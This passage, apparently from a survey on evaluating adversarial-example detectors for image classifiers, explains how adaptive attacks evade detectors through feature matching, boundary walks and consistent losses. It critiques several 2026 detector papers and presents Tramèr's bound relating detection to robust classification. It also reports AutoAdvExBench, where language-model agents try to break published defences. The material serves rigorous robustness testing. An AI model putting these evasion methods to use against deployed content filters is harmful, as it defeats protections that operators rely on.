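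Averaging scores over random perturbations can also help against a defence that isn't random. Tramèr and colleagues tested k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so the loss jumps between plateaus after tiny changes to the image. They estimated the slope of the loss over a wider neighbourhood, using 20,000 random perturbations per step for 100 steps, or about two million evaluations per image. Accuracy fell from the reported 13.1% to 0%, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained version.

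Some defences also try to stop attackers from estimating gradients through queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes one that shapes the gradient information an attacker can infer from the model's scores and adds about 15% to the computing time per prediction. Its evaluation covers attackers who can only query the model, so it doesn't show robustness against white-box attackers.

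### Copy the features of a clean image

Instead of lowering the detector's score, an attacker can imitate an image that the detector accepts. Let Φ(x) be the classifier's activations at some layer, and let x_t be a clean image from another class. Feature matching minimises

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_t)‖₂²

within the perturbation budget. If the match is exact, any score computed from those activations is the same for both images. The attacker therefore needs no gradient through the detector, and the detector can't refuse the altered image without also refusing x_t.

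Tramèr and colleagues matched the logits of a clean image to attack a detector that adds noise to an image and refuses it if the logits change in an unusual way. Ordinary PGD had failed because its errors were unusually confident, and minimum-norm attacks had failed because their errors were unusually sensitive to noise. Logit matching avoided both problems. It always fooled the classifier, and the simpler form of the detector caught 17% of the images, while a form with ten sources of noise caught 10%. When the researchers also averaged the matching loss over the noise, the detector caught none. The detector's designers had tried this kind of averaging, called EOT, with the usual PGD objective, but it had not been enough to defeat the detector.

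The guarantee covers only the layers that the attacker matches and those computed from them. A detector that uses the pixels or an earlier layer can still detect the change. The match may be poor within a small budget, especially on adversarially trained classifiers, whose features are harder to change. Kaya and colleagues found that images that each imitate one clean image can stand out when a detector analyzes them as a group.

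### Start from another class and walk back

PGD starts at the original image and looks for an accepted error. An attacker can instead start from a clean image of another class, which is already an accepted error unless the detector wrongly refuses it or the classifier gives it the original image's label. This image is too far from the original, so the attacker moves it closer while ensuring that the detector still accepts it and the classifier still gives it a different label from the original's.

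In the two-pixel example with the separate detector, suppose the clean image from the other class is at (−0.03, −0.5), a distance of 0.501 from the original. Moving straight towards the original reduces the distance to 0.479 before the label changes. Following the decision boundary sideways then reduces it to 0.447 at (−0.08, −0.44), which is at the detector's refusal threshold. No closer point keeps the other class's label and avoids refusal.

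The walk needs only the system's decision, so hard thresholds and flat scores don't matter. A simple version tries small random steps and keeps those that bring the image closer without causing a refusal or the right label. Tramèr and colleagues note that such decision-only attacks can match gradient attacks if they run until they stop improving. They do poorly against randomised defences, because one lucky answer can make a bad step look good. They also need many queries, and 10,000 queries to a detector as slow as the rewritten steganalysis detector would take nearly three hours.

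A binary search is much faster when the misclassified images that the detector accepts lie along a known line. The detector that counts attack steps also checks whether the prediction stays the same under random noise, so it refuses images that are too far from the decision boundary or too close to it. Tramèr and colleagues made a confident adversarial example, drew a line from it to the original image, and searched for a point that passed both tests. If a point failed both, they started again with a new example. This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with no detections.

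### The steganalysis detector, step by step

A substitute is a differentiable model that the attacker trains to behave like the defence. The more closely the two agree, the more an attack on the substitute proves about the defence. Tramèr and colleagues warn that using the same architecture isn't enough to make attacks transfer reliably. A substitute can also leave out a lot, as the steganalysis detector shows.

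Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2018) built the original detector in *Detection based Defense against Adversarial Examples from the Steganalysis Point of View*. Its simpler feature set, SPAM, describes how likely one difference between neighbouring pixels is to follow another. In a row of pixels with brightness 100, 102, 101, 101 and 104, subtracting each pixel from the one to its left gives −2, 1, 0 and −3, so the transitions are −2 to 1, 1 to 0, and 0 to −3. The detector counts such transitions in eight directions, ignores differences beyond ±3, and converts the counts into probabilities. Liu and colleagues used runs of three differences, which gives 7³ = 343 probabilities for the horizontal and vertical directions and another 343 for the diagonals.

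If the detector rounds the differences to whole numbers, the features are a step function of the pixels. Raising the middle pixel from 101 to 101.4 changes nothing, but raising it to 102 changes all three transitions at once. An ensemble of linear classifiers makes the final decision, and Liu and colleagues argued that attacks designed for neural network detectors couldn't be applied to it directly.

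Bryniarski and colleagues replaced both parts. For the features, they made the amount each difference adds to the count depend on its size. A difference of 2.4 in the cell for 2 adds 2.4/2 = 1.2 instead of 1, which gives the count a slope of 1/2. The formula is rough because it divides by zero in the cell for zero and provides no gradient for moving a difference into a cell from outside. A triangular count would avoid the first problem and reduce the second, because a difference of 2.4 would add 0.6 to the cell for 2 and 0.4 to the cell for 3.

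They trained a three-layer neural network on the SPAM features as the detector instead of reimplementing the ensemble, which they considered inessential to the defence. They wanted to test whether SPAM features can reliably reveal adversarial examples. Their attack almost always succeeded, which is strong evidence that the features aren't reliable with this network. But the results don't show whether the same images would fool the ensemble. Including it would probably have been feasible, since the sum of the linear classifiers' scores is a natural substitute for their votes.

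They also left out the larger Spatial Rich Model (SRM) set of 34,671 features because they expected it to add only a marginal benefit. That fits Liu and colleagues' results for sign-step attacks but not for the Carlini-Wagner l2 attack, where SPAM detected 68% of adversarial examples and SRM detected 91%. Giving more weight in SRM to the pixels an attacker is likely to change raised detection to 93%. The attack on the substitute therefore did not test the strongest versions of the detector.

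Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, tested related detectors with l2 attacks that didn't use any detector's gradient. They ran PGD, then chose how to round each pixel to a whole brightness level. Their method borrows from steganography, which hides messages in images, and gives each change ℓ a penalty of ℓ²/σ², where σ² measures how noisy the surrounding area is. It searches for the rounding with the lowest total penalty that keeps the wrong label. For the same gradient, a pixel with σ² = 9 can therefore change up to nine times as much as one with σ² = 1. The most effective version also encourages neighbouring pixels and colour channels to change in the same direction.

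The table gives results on ImageNet, with detectors set to reject 5% of clean images. Lengths are averages on the 0-to-1 pixel scale.

| Rounding method | l2 length | Wrong label | Caught by colour SRM | Caught by SRNet, a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest perturbation | 0.33 | 88.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| Hardest to detect | 0.91 | 88.2% | 3.8% | 20.7% |

The perturbations were almost three times as long but still well below the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0. This shows that a detector based on rich features can fail against l2 attacks on images with whole-number pixels, which is part of what Bryniarski and colleagues left out. However, Bonnet and colleagues used a single linear classifier with the colour features and trained all their detectors only on FGSM adversarial examples. They left open whether a detector trained on the new, harder-to-detect images would catch them.

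## What makes an attack adaptive enough to be a fair test?

An attack designed for a particular defence can still be weak. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They then examined 13 defences from three leading machine learning conferences. Almost all of the designers had tried an adaptive attack, but stronger ones substantially lowered the accuracy claimed in every paper. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to cover different ideas before they knew which would fail, and they reported every result. They also contacted all the designers, and all but one team, which didn't respond, agreed that the attacks worked.

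None of these attacks needed a new technique. Designers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without working out how the new defence differed.

### What the designers' own attacks missed

Tramèr and colleagues began each analysis by reading the paper and the code and listing reasons the defence might fail. They then ran the simplest attack that could test these reasons, usually gradient descent on a new loss, and used its failures to improve it. They added complications only when a simple attack failed, because it is hard to tell why a complicated one fails.

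The 13 defences included the detector that adds noise and checks for unusual shifts in the logits, and the one that counts how many attack steps it takes to change the label. Their designers had tried adaptive attacks on both, with little success. The attacks that finally worked were logit matching and a binary search along a line between two images. Each only had to find a kind of image that the detector was bound to accept, rather than imitate the whole detector.

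A weak attack can also make the defence itself worse if it is used in training. Many of the 13 papers reported that combining their idea with adversarial training worked better than either alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many of these combinations were less robust than plain adversarial training, as had happened with thermometer encoding, because a network trained on a weak attack doesn't learn to resist a stronger one.

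### The loss has to agree with the rejection rule

An attack on a classifier that can refuse should target the acceptance rule the classifier will use in deployment, with the same score and threshold. An attack that ignores this rule doesn't optimize for acceptance, so it finds accepted errors only by chance. The threshold must also be the one used to measure the reported false positive rate. Otherwise, a paper could report clean accuracy at a lenient threshold and robustness at a strict one.

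An attack's loss can include the refusal rule and still favour the wrong images. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even when the optimiser works perfectly.

The two-pixel example with a separate detector shows this. The attack succeeds if the margin m and the detector score g are both negative. Minimising m + g within the budget of 0.5 leads to a point where the sum is −0.58, but m is 1.21 there, so the label is still correct. Points that satisfy both conditions do exist, but their sums are higher, so a perfect optimiser passes them over. The larger of the two scores,

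max(m(x + δ), g(x + δ)),

is consistent, because it is negative exactly when both conditions hold. Its lowest value in the ball is −0.11, at about (−0.04, −0.50), where the system accepts a wrong label.

An attack that follows the gradient of this maximum works on whichever score is currently higher, similar to selective PGD. This may not be the fastest method on a real network, where the two scores can have very different scales. But an evaluator who uses another loss can still compute the maximum at every step and keep the image with the lowest value. If images with excellent values of the chosen loss regularly have a positive maximum, that loss is flawed.

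### Extra freedom should never hurt the attacker

A larger perturbation budget, more computing time or more knowledge can't make the best possible attack worse, since the attacker can always ignore what isn't useful. If the measured results do get worse, the search is failing. Evaluators can easily check for this by increasing each of the three in turn.

One test of whether an attack is adaptive enough is to run it with an unlimited budget. On CIFAR-10, an l2 budget of 55.4 allows every possible image, so accuracy must fall to zero, not just to the 10% of random guessing. This test is particularly useful for classifiers that can refuse, because it reveals attacks that get stuck in the reject region.

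Another check is to increase the number of steps and restarts until the result stops changing. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of success on every image, independently of other runs. Accuracy is then 90% after one run, 35% after ten, and 0.5% after fifty. A paper that reported only the first figure would describe a broken defence as a strong one. But a stable result doesn't prove that the search was good, because if the gradient is exactly zero, the attack gives the same result however many steps it takes.

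A third comparison uses attacks that see only the system's decisions. They have less information than a white-box attack, so they shouldn't find adversarial examples that it missed. If they do, the gradients or the loss are probably misleading. The same reasoning applies if a one-step attack outperforms a hundred-step one, or if an attack that ignores the detector gets past it more often than one that targets it.

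### Counting successes and measuring distances

An attacker who has several methods will use whichever works on a given image, so evaluators should record whether any attack succeeded on each image, as in Goodfellow's attack bundling. To count as a success, the same altered image must be both misclassified and accepted. If half the images change their label and half get past the detector, the share that do both could be anywhere from zero to half.

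Checking the norm can reveal that an attack had a smaller or larger budget than intended. Many networks first subtract an average from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation, which is about 0.25 on CIFAR-10. If the attack code applies an l2 budget of 0.5 after this step, the real budget is about 0.125, a quarter of the intended one. The safest check is to save the final image, reload it, and measure its l2 distance from the original on the 0-to-1 scale.

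### Testing the attack itself

*Indicators of Attack Failure*, the 2021 paper that showed how badly the first attack on Deep Neural Rejection had failed, turns several of these checks into numbers. Besides the checks for unlimited budget and unfinished optimisation, its indicators detect zero or unavailable gradients, predictions that change when the same image goes through the system twice, and runs that pass through an adversarial example but return some other point. This last failure happens easily when a system can refuse, because a run may cross a region where the system accepts misclassified inputs and end in the reject region. Another indicator compares results on a substitute model with results on the real defence. If the attack succeeds only on the substitute, the substitute is too different from the defence.

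In 2022, Zimmermann and colleagues proposed a more direct test, which is to plant an adversarial example and check whether the attack finds it. They replace only the network's last layer with a small two-class classifier, trained separately for each test image. The training data are slightly altered copies of that image, most with the original label and at least one, close to the edge of the permitted ball, with the other label. The new classifier therefore has an adversarial example within ε by construction. If an attack can't find any, its failure on the original network isn't evidence that the network is robust. In their experiments, the original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed this test.

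For a classifier that can refuse, the planted point must also be one that the detector accepts. The evaluator has to make the point hard to find by chance, or random noise would also pass the test. Finding it is only a minimum requirement, because real adversarial examples may be harder to find.

### Four detector papers from 2026

Recent detector papers include attacks that use the detector's score, so whether the test is fair depends on how good those attacks are. USAD measures the spread of activations across groups of images and their response to noise. GeoDetect, which works on vision-language models, measures where an image's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, lies relative to those of clean images. GraphRectify transfers a detector from one network to another. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh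 and Razavi-Far (2026) compare an image with a fixed set of text prompts, summarise the similarities in 43 numbers, and train a small network to classify the result.

The table gives one typical result from each, in per cent. The limits are l-infinity budgets.

| Detector | Measure | Limit | Steps | Attack ignores the detector | Attack targets the detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues (USAD), groups of 50 | detection rate | 4/255 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
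| *GeoDetect*, nearest-neighbour score | AUC | 8/255 | 10 | 99.8 | 51.4 |
| *GraphRectify*, average of four attacks | AUC | 8/255 | 1 to 100 | – | 87.7 |
| Vashagh and Razavi-Far, PGD on CIFAR-10 | AUC | 0.04 | 20 | 98.9 | 82.4 |

USAD's perfect score under the adaptive attack can't be its worst case. Zhou and colleagues also ran AutoAttack, which uses no information about the detector, with a budget of 1/255, and USAD detected groups of 50 of those images only 30% of the time. Those images also lie within 4/255, so an attacker with the larger budget could have used them. The smaller budget may fool the classifier on fewer images, but an attacker who needs 50 can choose the ones that work.

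The adaptive attack was probably too short. The paper's iterative attacks take five steps, each a fifth of the budget, which leaves little room to correct a bad step. The objective also subtracts the detector's statistic from the classifier's loss with a fixed weight of 1, although the two have different scales.

A longer l2 attack in the same paper did better, reducing USAD's detection rate to 44.8%. It ran the Carlini-Wagner method for 200 steps with an added detector term, again with fixed weights. The mean perturbation was only 0.072, about a seventh of the customary l2 budget of 0.5, so the attacker could have made much larger changes. But the result also favours the attacker in one respect, because a perturbation this small might not survive being saved as an ordinary image file. If spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, it would change each value by a third of a brightness level, which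 rounding would remove.

An attacker can evade a group detector without any gradient by sending fewer adversarial images at a time. The next table gives USAD's detection rate (%) for ordinary PGD images, with a budget of 8/255, mixed with clean ones.

| Adversarial share | 50 images | 200 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0 | 88.9 | 96.1 |
| 5% | 15.0 | 31.9 | 39.6 |
| 2% | 5.0 | 9.4 | 11.1 |

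When one image in 50 is adversarial, USAD raises the alarm no more than 5% of the time, which is its intended false alarm rate. Zhou and colleagues show that if the adversarial share is halved, USAD needs about four times as much data to reach the same detection rate. Larger groups of images help less and less, because USAD compares them with a fixed set of 100 clean images. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose USAD as a monitor to use alongside detectors for single images.

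The adaptive attack in *GeoDetect* subtracts 0.1 times the detector's score from its main loss and runs for ten steps. That was enough to defeat the nearest-neighbour score, which measures an embedding's average distance from the ten closest clean ones. Across four models and two collections of captioned photographs, the score's highest AUC under this attack was 74.5%, and on two of the models it fell to about 51%, no better than guessing. *GeoDetect* still concludes that the detector "remains robust".

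The version based on local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) held up better on one of the two collections, with AUCs between 84% and 95%. On the other, the AUC for one model fell from 99.4% to 31.6%, so the detector usually rated adversarial images as less suspicious than clean ones. In a few tests, the adaptive attack was easier to detect than the ordinary one. For the model ALBEF, the AUC was 74.3% under the ordinary attack and 89.8% under the adaptive one. An attacker would use the ordinary attack, so the lower figure is the relevant one. The rise also suggests that the LID gradient is misleading, as it was in 2018, when Athalye and colleagues evaded an LID detector by ignoring its gradient.

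GeoDetect compares each image with a random batch of clean ones. The evaluation uses different batches for the attack and for detection, to keep the attacker from exploiting a particular batch. That is reasonable, but a stronger attacker would average the score over many batches, as it would with any other source of randomness.

All of GraphRectify's final tests target both the classifier and the detector, which is better practice than using ordinary attacks. The code also converts the budget correctly when it normalises the images. But the most thorough attack was the least effective. The AUC was 83.6% against a single-step attack, 87.4% against 20 steps of PGD, and 91.2% against a 100-step attack modelled on Auto-PGD.

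The loss may explain this. It adds the classifier's cross-entropy to a detector term with equal weights, and cross-entropy has no upper limit. Suppose one altered image has a cross-entropy of 6 and a detector score of −1, so the detector accepts it. The true class has a probability of only 0.25%, so the label is already wrong. Another image has a cross-entropy of 15 and a detector score of 4, so the detector catches it. The objective is 5.7 for the first image and 11.0 for the second, so maximizing it favors the image that fails. More steps allow the attack to move further in the wrong direction.

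*GraphRectify* argues that its attacks must be effective because they reduce the classifier's accuracy from 85% to 9%. The drop shows that the attacks fool the classifier, but not that they are good at evading the detector. The paper also averages the AUC over the four attacks instead of keeping the most successful result for each image.

The attacks may also have used an incomplete gradient. The detector corrects the new network's features using reference features from the old one, which the paper describes as "detached". In code, that normally means no gradient passes through them. If the attacks used the same code, they ignored part of the way the detector's score depends on the image. The effect could be small, since the correction can change each feature by at most 0.1. But two simpler versions without the reference features had an average AUC of 81.9%, compared with 87.7% for the full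 detector, and the missing gradient could account for some of that advantage. Rerunning the attacks with this gradient included would show whether it does.

**Response profiles.** The main tests use attacks that target only the classifier, and the AUC is usually above 95%. In most of them, the detector has also trained on examples from the attack it faces. These results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform against an informed attacker. On one set of photographs, Vashagh and Razavi-Far found that the classifier's plain confidence had an AUC of 99.98% against the Carlini-Wagner attack, slightly higher than their own detector's 99.5%, even though an attacker can easily manipulate confidence.

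They also compared their detector with four geometric ones, using attacks that targeted each detector. On CIFAR-10, its average AUC over three attacks was 79.3%, compared with 69.3% for the best of the others. The new detector may well be better, but it is also harder to attack with gradients because it combines many measurements, some of them computed on shifted or blurred copies of the image. With the same amount of computation per attack, its measured AUC could therefore be further above its true worst case than the simpler detectors' AUCs are above theirs.

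One of the three attacks minimises the l2 length of the change, but the main adaptive tests of the other detectors limit its l-infinity norm. These papers therefore provide little evidence about robustness at the usual l2 budgets. The detectors' designers also ran all the attacks themselves, and an outside evaluator could fix every weakness described here in a few runs.

### Can the design of attacks be automated?

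Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. That holds for a fixed procedure such as AutoAttack, but not necessarily for a language model that can read a paper and write a new attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that measures this ability. The model receives a defence's description and code, and has to produce altered images that fool the defence. Scoring only requires running the defence on those images.

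The benchmark contains 51 implementations from research papers and 24 from a Google course designed to teach people to evaluate robustness. The course versions implement real defences in readable code. To find the research implementations, Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied defences with public code. Most of these still didn't run after a few hours of work, often because they relied on outdated software, which left only 46 papers. Independent testing is therefore difficult for most published defences, whatever their quality.

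An agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course defences but only 13% of the research ones. The agent that did best on the research defences broke 21% of them and 54% of the course defences. Adding a published attack on the defence to the model's instructions didn't help significantly, which suggests that the models struggled to implement an attack even when given the idea. These scores date from March 2025, and models have improved so much since then that the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

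An agent's failure to break a defence doesn't prove that the defence is robust, just as a failed PGD run doesn't. A successful attack doesn't always count against the published method either, since Carlini and colleagues may have used a simplified version or poor settings. Automation could still change which defences get tested. Carlini and colleagues note that researchers don't usually consider breaking a single defence publishable, and that attack papers tend to cover eight or more at once. A defence that attracts no attention may never face an outside attack, and an agent could provide one with little effort.

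### Objections to worst-case testing

Real attackers, such as someone trying to get a picture past a content filter, rarely have the network's weights or the rejection threshold. A defence that stops them is useful even if a white-box attack defeats it. This justifies testing weaker attackers in addition to the white-box attacker. A result against a limited attacker depends on a guess about what that attacker can learn, and the guess may soon be out of date. Carlini and Wagner fooled Grosse's detector without access to it, by attacking a substitute. All 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues tested were also claimed to withstand white-box attacks, so they failed to do what was claimed. A paper can limit its claim to weaker attackers and be judged on that claim.

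Most attackers outside a laboratory don't have to keep a perturbation's l2 norm below a limit such as 0.5, and they may prefer to crop the image, rotate it or cover part of it. A good l2 result therefore can't show that a system is safe in use, but a bad result is still informative because these attackers can make small changes too. Evaluators can test other kinds of change alongside l2 perturbations. For instance, one of the attacks that Vashagh and Razavi-Far used bends the image slightly instead of adding a limited amount to each pixel.

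Failed attacks can give weaker or stronger evidence that a defence is robust, even though for most large networks they can't rule out a better attack. This answers the last objection, that a defence can never pass because designers would have to prove a negative. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained kept most of its reported accuracy under later attacks, while Deep Neural Rejection lost nearly all of its reported accuracy. The checks above would have exposed that weakness before publication, and they take far less work than inventing a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues don't dismiss the ideas behind the 13 defences. Some versions may improve robustness, but a convincing claim requires testing against a strong adaptive attack. Designers can help by releasing the trained network, the detector and the exact threshold, so that others can test the same system.

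## Does the option to refuse make a classifier harder to attack?

A classifier that can refuse seems to have an easier task, because it only has to detect that something is wrong with an altered image, while an ordinary classifier has to identify what the image originally showed. Tramèr proved that, if computing time doesn't matter, the option to refuse at most doubles the perturbation budget a classifier can withstand.

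### From refusing to classifying

Let f be a classifier with a reject option, and let β be its robust error with detection at budget ε, which counts refusals of clean images as errors but not refusals of altered ones. Tramèr turns f into a classifier g that always answers:

1. Run f on the image. If f gives a label, return it.
2. If f refuses, search all the images within ε/2 for one that f accepts, and return its label.
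3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

The robust error of g at a budget of ε/2 is at most β. To see why, suppose f is robust on a clean image x with true label y. Then f labels x as y, and it either answers y or refuses everywhere within ε of x. An attacker with a budget of ε/2 changes x into x̂.

- If f accepts x̂, its label must be y, because x̂ is within ε of x.
- If f refuses x̂, the search can't come back empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and f accepts x. The search may find some other accepted image x′ instead. But then ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − x̂‖ + ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, so the label of x′ must also be y.

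In both cases g returns y, so g withstands perturbations of size ε/2 on every image where f withstands perturbations of size ε. On clean images, g is at least as accurate as f because it copies every label that f gives.

For example, suppose the images lie along a line, with a picture of a cat at 0. The classifier f answers "cat" up to 0.1, refuses from 0.1 to 0.5, and answers "dog" beyond 0.5, so it withstands ε = 0.5. If the attacker moves the picture to 0.25, f refuses, and g searches from 0 to 0.5, where the only label f gives is "cat". If the attacker moves it to 0.3, g searches from 0.05 to 0.55. That range includes some images f labels "dog", so g may get the label wrong.

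The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which holds for l2, l-infinity and every other metric. It doesn't cover adversarial patches, which change one connected area of a picture, because the size of a patch is not a metric. For example, two nine-pixel patches in opposite corners add up to a change that no single 18-pixel patch can make.

### From classifying to refusing

The converse starts with a classifier h that is robust at ε/2. The new system refuses an image if h's label changes anywhere within ε/2 of it, and otherwise returns h's label. It therefore accepts every clean image on which h is robust.

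Suppose an attacker moves such an image by up to ε and the system still accepts it. Then h gives the same label everywhere within ε/2 of the altered image. The midpoint between the clean image and the altered one lies in that region, but it is also within ε/2 of the clean image, where h is right. The accepted label is therefore correct. (Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof needs a midpoint, which norms provide and some other metrics don't.)

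In the two-pixel example, the decision boundary is 0.40 from the original image. A system that refuses every image within 0.39 of the boundary still accepts the original, and the attacker now has to move it 0.79, almost twice as far, to get a wrong label accepted. But a change of only 0.01 is enough to cause a refusal, and robust error with detection does not count that refusal as an error.

This construction also lowers clean accuracy to the robust accuracy of h. If h labels 95% of clean images correctly but is robust at ε/2 on only 80%, the new system gives the right label for 80% of clean images. Designers of detectors usually accept a loss of 5% or 10%. CPR, the defence by Chen and colleagues, is a practical version of the same idea, usually with a smaller radius.

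### The link to error-correcting codes

Searching for a nearby accepted image is analogous to minimum-distance decoding, which replaces a message damaged by noise with the nearest valid one. To send one bit, a sender can transmit it three times, so that only 000 and 111 are valid. One or two flipped bits always produce an invalid message, so the receiver can detect up to two errors, but it can correct only one. If one flip turns 000 into 001, decoding correctly gives 000, but if two flips turn it into 011, decoding gives 111, which is wrong.

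In general, a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. For a classifier, a clean image corresponds to a valid message and a perturbation to the noise, but distance is measured with a norm instead of by counting flipped bits.

### Why the implied classifier is a reason for doubt

Nobody could run g on real images, because line 2 requires searching the whole ball around an image, which is intractable for a deep network. A gradient search could replace it, but g's output would be a guess whenever that search failed. The theorem also doesn't break any detector, since it produces no adversarial examples.

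Tramèr's result shows that a claim about detection is also a claim about classification. It would be surprising if a robust classifier needed no more training data than f and gained its extra robustness only from computing time when it is used. Tramèr knows of no way to gain robustness like that. The existence of a robust classifier would not in itself be surprising, because people easily recognise slightly altered pictures.

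The evidence suggests that a lack of training data, rather than computing power, limits robust classification. Schmidt and colleagues proved for an artificial problem that robust classification needs more training examples than ordinary classification, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on its own training images, so a lack of computing power doesn't seem to limit it. Tramèr acknowledges that this isn't proof. For some artificial problems, robust classifiers exist but no efficient ones do. If extra computation could make classifiers much more robust on real images too, a detector could be far better than we would expect from today's classifiers.

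Some limits on classifiers also carry over to systems that refuse. If no classifier can get its robust error below β at a budget of ε, no classifier with a reject option can do so at 2ε. (Tramèr's text gives this second budget as ε/2, but the theorem supports 2ε.)

The factor of two compares the best possible systems, so a reject option may help a particular network by more than that. A network that is far less robust than it could be has more to gain.

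### Twelve of 14 detectors claimed too much

Tramèr compared the claims of 14 published detectors with the best classifiers at half the budget. Few of the papers reported robust error with detection, so he estimated a lower limit on the accuracy they claimed:

100% − (clean error + adversarial examples missed + clean images rejected).

For example, a detector by Raghuram and colleagues used a CIFAR-10 classifier with a clean error of 5%. Under an adaptive l2 attack with ε = 4, the detector missed at most 19% of adversarial examples while rejecting at most 20% of clean images. The claimed accuracy was therefore at least 100 − (5 + 19 + 20) = 56%. By the theorem, this implies that a classifier exists with 56% accuracy at ε = 2, while the best one Tramèr knew of had 10%. The estimate is cautious because it counts an image twice if the classifier mislabels it and the detector also rejects it.

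The table lists all the l2 claims, which come from Raghuram and from groups led by Ma, Yin, Feinman, Miller and Xu. The last column shows the best classifier available for comparison in 2021.

| Detector | Images | ε | Claimed accuracy | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma | MNIST | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram | MNIST | 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| Yin | CIFAR-10 | 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
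| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Xu | ImageNet | 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |

Miller's claim of 75% at ε = 2.9 implies 75% at 1.45, which is 45 percentage points above the best classifier. Raghuram's MNIST claim is doubtful even without the theorem. A budget of 8.9 is much larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often submit that other digit.

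Counting the l-infinity claims, the results claimed for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier better than any known. Tramèr's main explanation is that most of the papers tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector.

Passing this check doesn't show that a detector works. Roth and colleagues claimed 66% for their noise-adding detector at an l-infinity budget of 8/255, well below the best classifier's 79% at 4/255. Tramèr and colleagues had already broken that detector with logit matching. Feinman's claim is only 7 points too high, but Carlini and Wagner had fooled his dropout detector with perturbations averaging 1.1, well below the budget of 2.7.

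### Do the claims look better against newer classifiers?

Classifiers have improved since 2021, but the RobustBench leaderboard ranks CIFAR-10 networks under l2 only at ε = 0.5. By early 2025, its best networks had accuracies in the mid-80s at that size, a few points higher than in 2021. These results are enough to recheck Yin's claim of 90%. A system that withstands perturbations of 1.7 also withstands those of 1.0, so the claim implies a classifier with at least 90% accuracy at 0.5, which would still have been a record in early 2025.

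Miller and Raghuram claimed lower accuracies at larger budgets, and a score at ε = 0.5 isn't enough to judge those claims. The 30% and 10% in the table may be too low a standard, because researchers mostly tune l2 networks for ε = 0.5, and a network that is more robust at that budget can be less robust at a larger one. A network trained for larger budgets would probably do better at 1.45 or 2, but is unlikely to do 45 points better.

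Two of the l-infinity claims are easier to compare with newer results. Lee and colleagues claimed 81% robust accuracy at 20/255, and Li and colleagues claimed 80% at 26/255. Each claim implies a classifier with at least 80% robust accuracy at 8/255. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust networks that had between 27% and 64% at that budget, and the best on the leaderboard had about 75% by early 2025.

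### Certified systems show the same factor of two

Certified defences come with a proof of their accuracy under attack, so a weak attack can't inflate their results. Tramèr compared a certified classifier by Zhang and colleagues with a certified detector by Sheikholeslami and colleagues on CIFAR-10. The classifier had a proven accuracy of 39% at an l-infinity limit of 4/255, and the detector had 37% at 8/255. Doubling both limits lowered these accuracies to 33% and 32%.

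These results fit the converse theorem closely. A certified classifier becomes a detector that is practical to run if it refuses every image for which the proof of a constant label fails. This detector refuses more images than necessary, because the proof can fail even when the label is constant.

But the match is weaker evidence than it looks, because extra computing time can improve a certificate. In principle, one could check every image in the ball. An inefficient classifier with a much better certificate would therefore not be surprising, and a certified detector that beat the factor of two wouldn't be suspicious in the way an uncertified one would be.

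### Training the detector on attacks against itself

Adversarial training makes classifiers more robust but usually less accurate on clean images. In *VanillaBench*, robust CIFAR-10 networks trained against l-infinity attacks were 4.8 to 7.8 points less accurate than ordinary networks with the same architecture. One way to avoid this loss of accuracy is to leave the classifier unchanged and train only the detector.

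Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, trained detectors that were themselves image networks, first on ordinary PGD examples, which the detectors then recognised almost perfectly. But orthogonal and selective PGD, which also target the detector, succeeded about 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 98% or more on images of house numbers and a 50-class part of ImageNet. These rates are for an l-infinity budget of 16/255, with 5% of clean images rejected. They then trained the detectors for 20 more rounds on fresh examples from orthogonal PGD, and the average success rates fell to 1% or 2% on CIFAR-10 and about zero on the other two datasets.

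One of the CIFAR-10 classifiers had a clean error of 6%, its detector rejected 5% of clean images, and the attacks almost never succeeded. Under Tramèr's formula, these results give a robust accuracy of about 89% at 16/255 and would imply a classifier with 89% at 8/255, far above the leaderboard's best.

Robustness also rose with the attack budget, which is a familiar sign of failing attacks. In a comparison with other detectors, the new detector's robust accuracy was 99.2% at ε = 0.01 and 99.8% at 8/255. At some budgets below 16/255, the attack on one of the detectors succeeded up to 17% of the time. Lapid and colleagues take the high, flat loss of the attacks after training as a sign of robustness, but gradient masking would look the same.

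### A verifier that checks the classifier's answer

Vashagh and Razavi-Far make a more modest claim for the detector they presented in *Learning to Verify* in November 2026. A fixed classifier labels the image, and a second network, the verifier, gives its own probability for that label. The system refuses the image if this probability is below a threshold, which is set separately for each class to reject about 5% of clean images.

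The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. At each training step, a seven-step PGD attack with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 looks for an image that

- makes the classifier choose a target class,
- makes the verifier lose the true label, and
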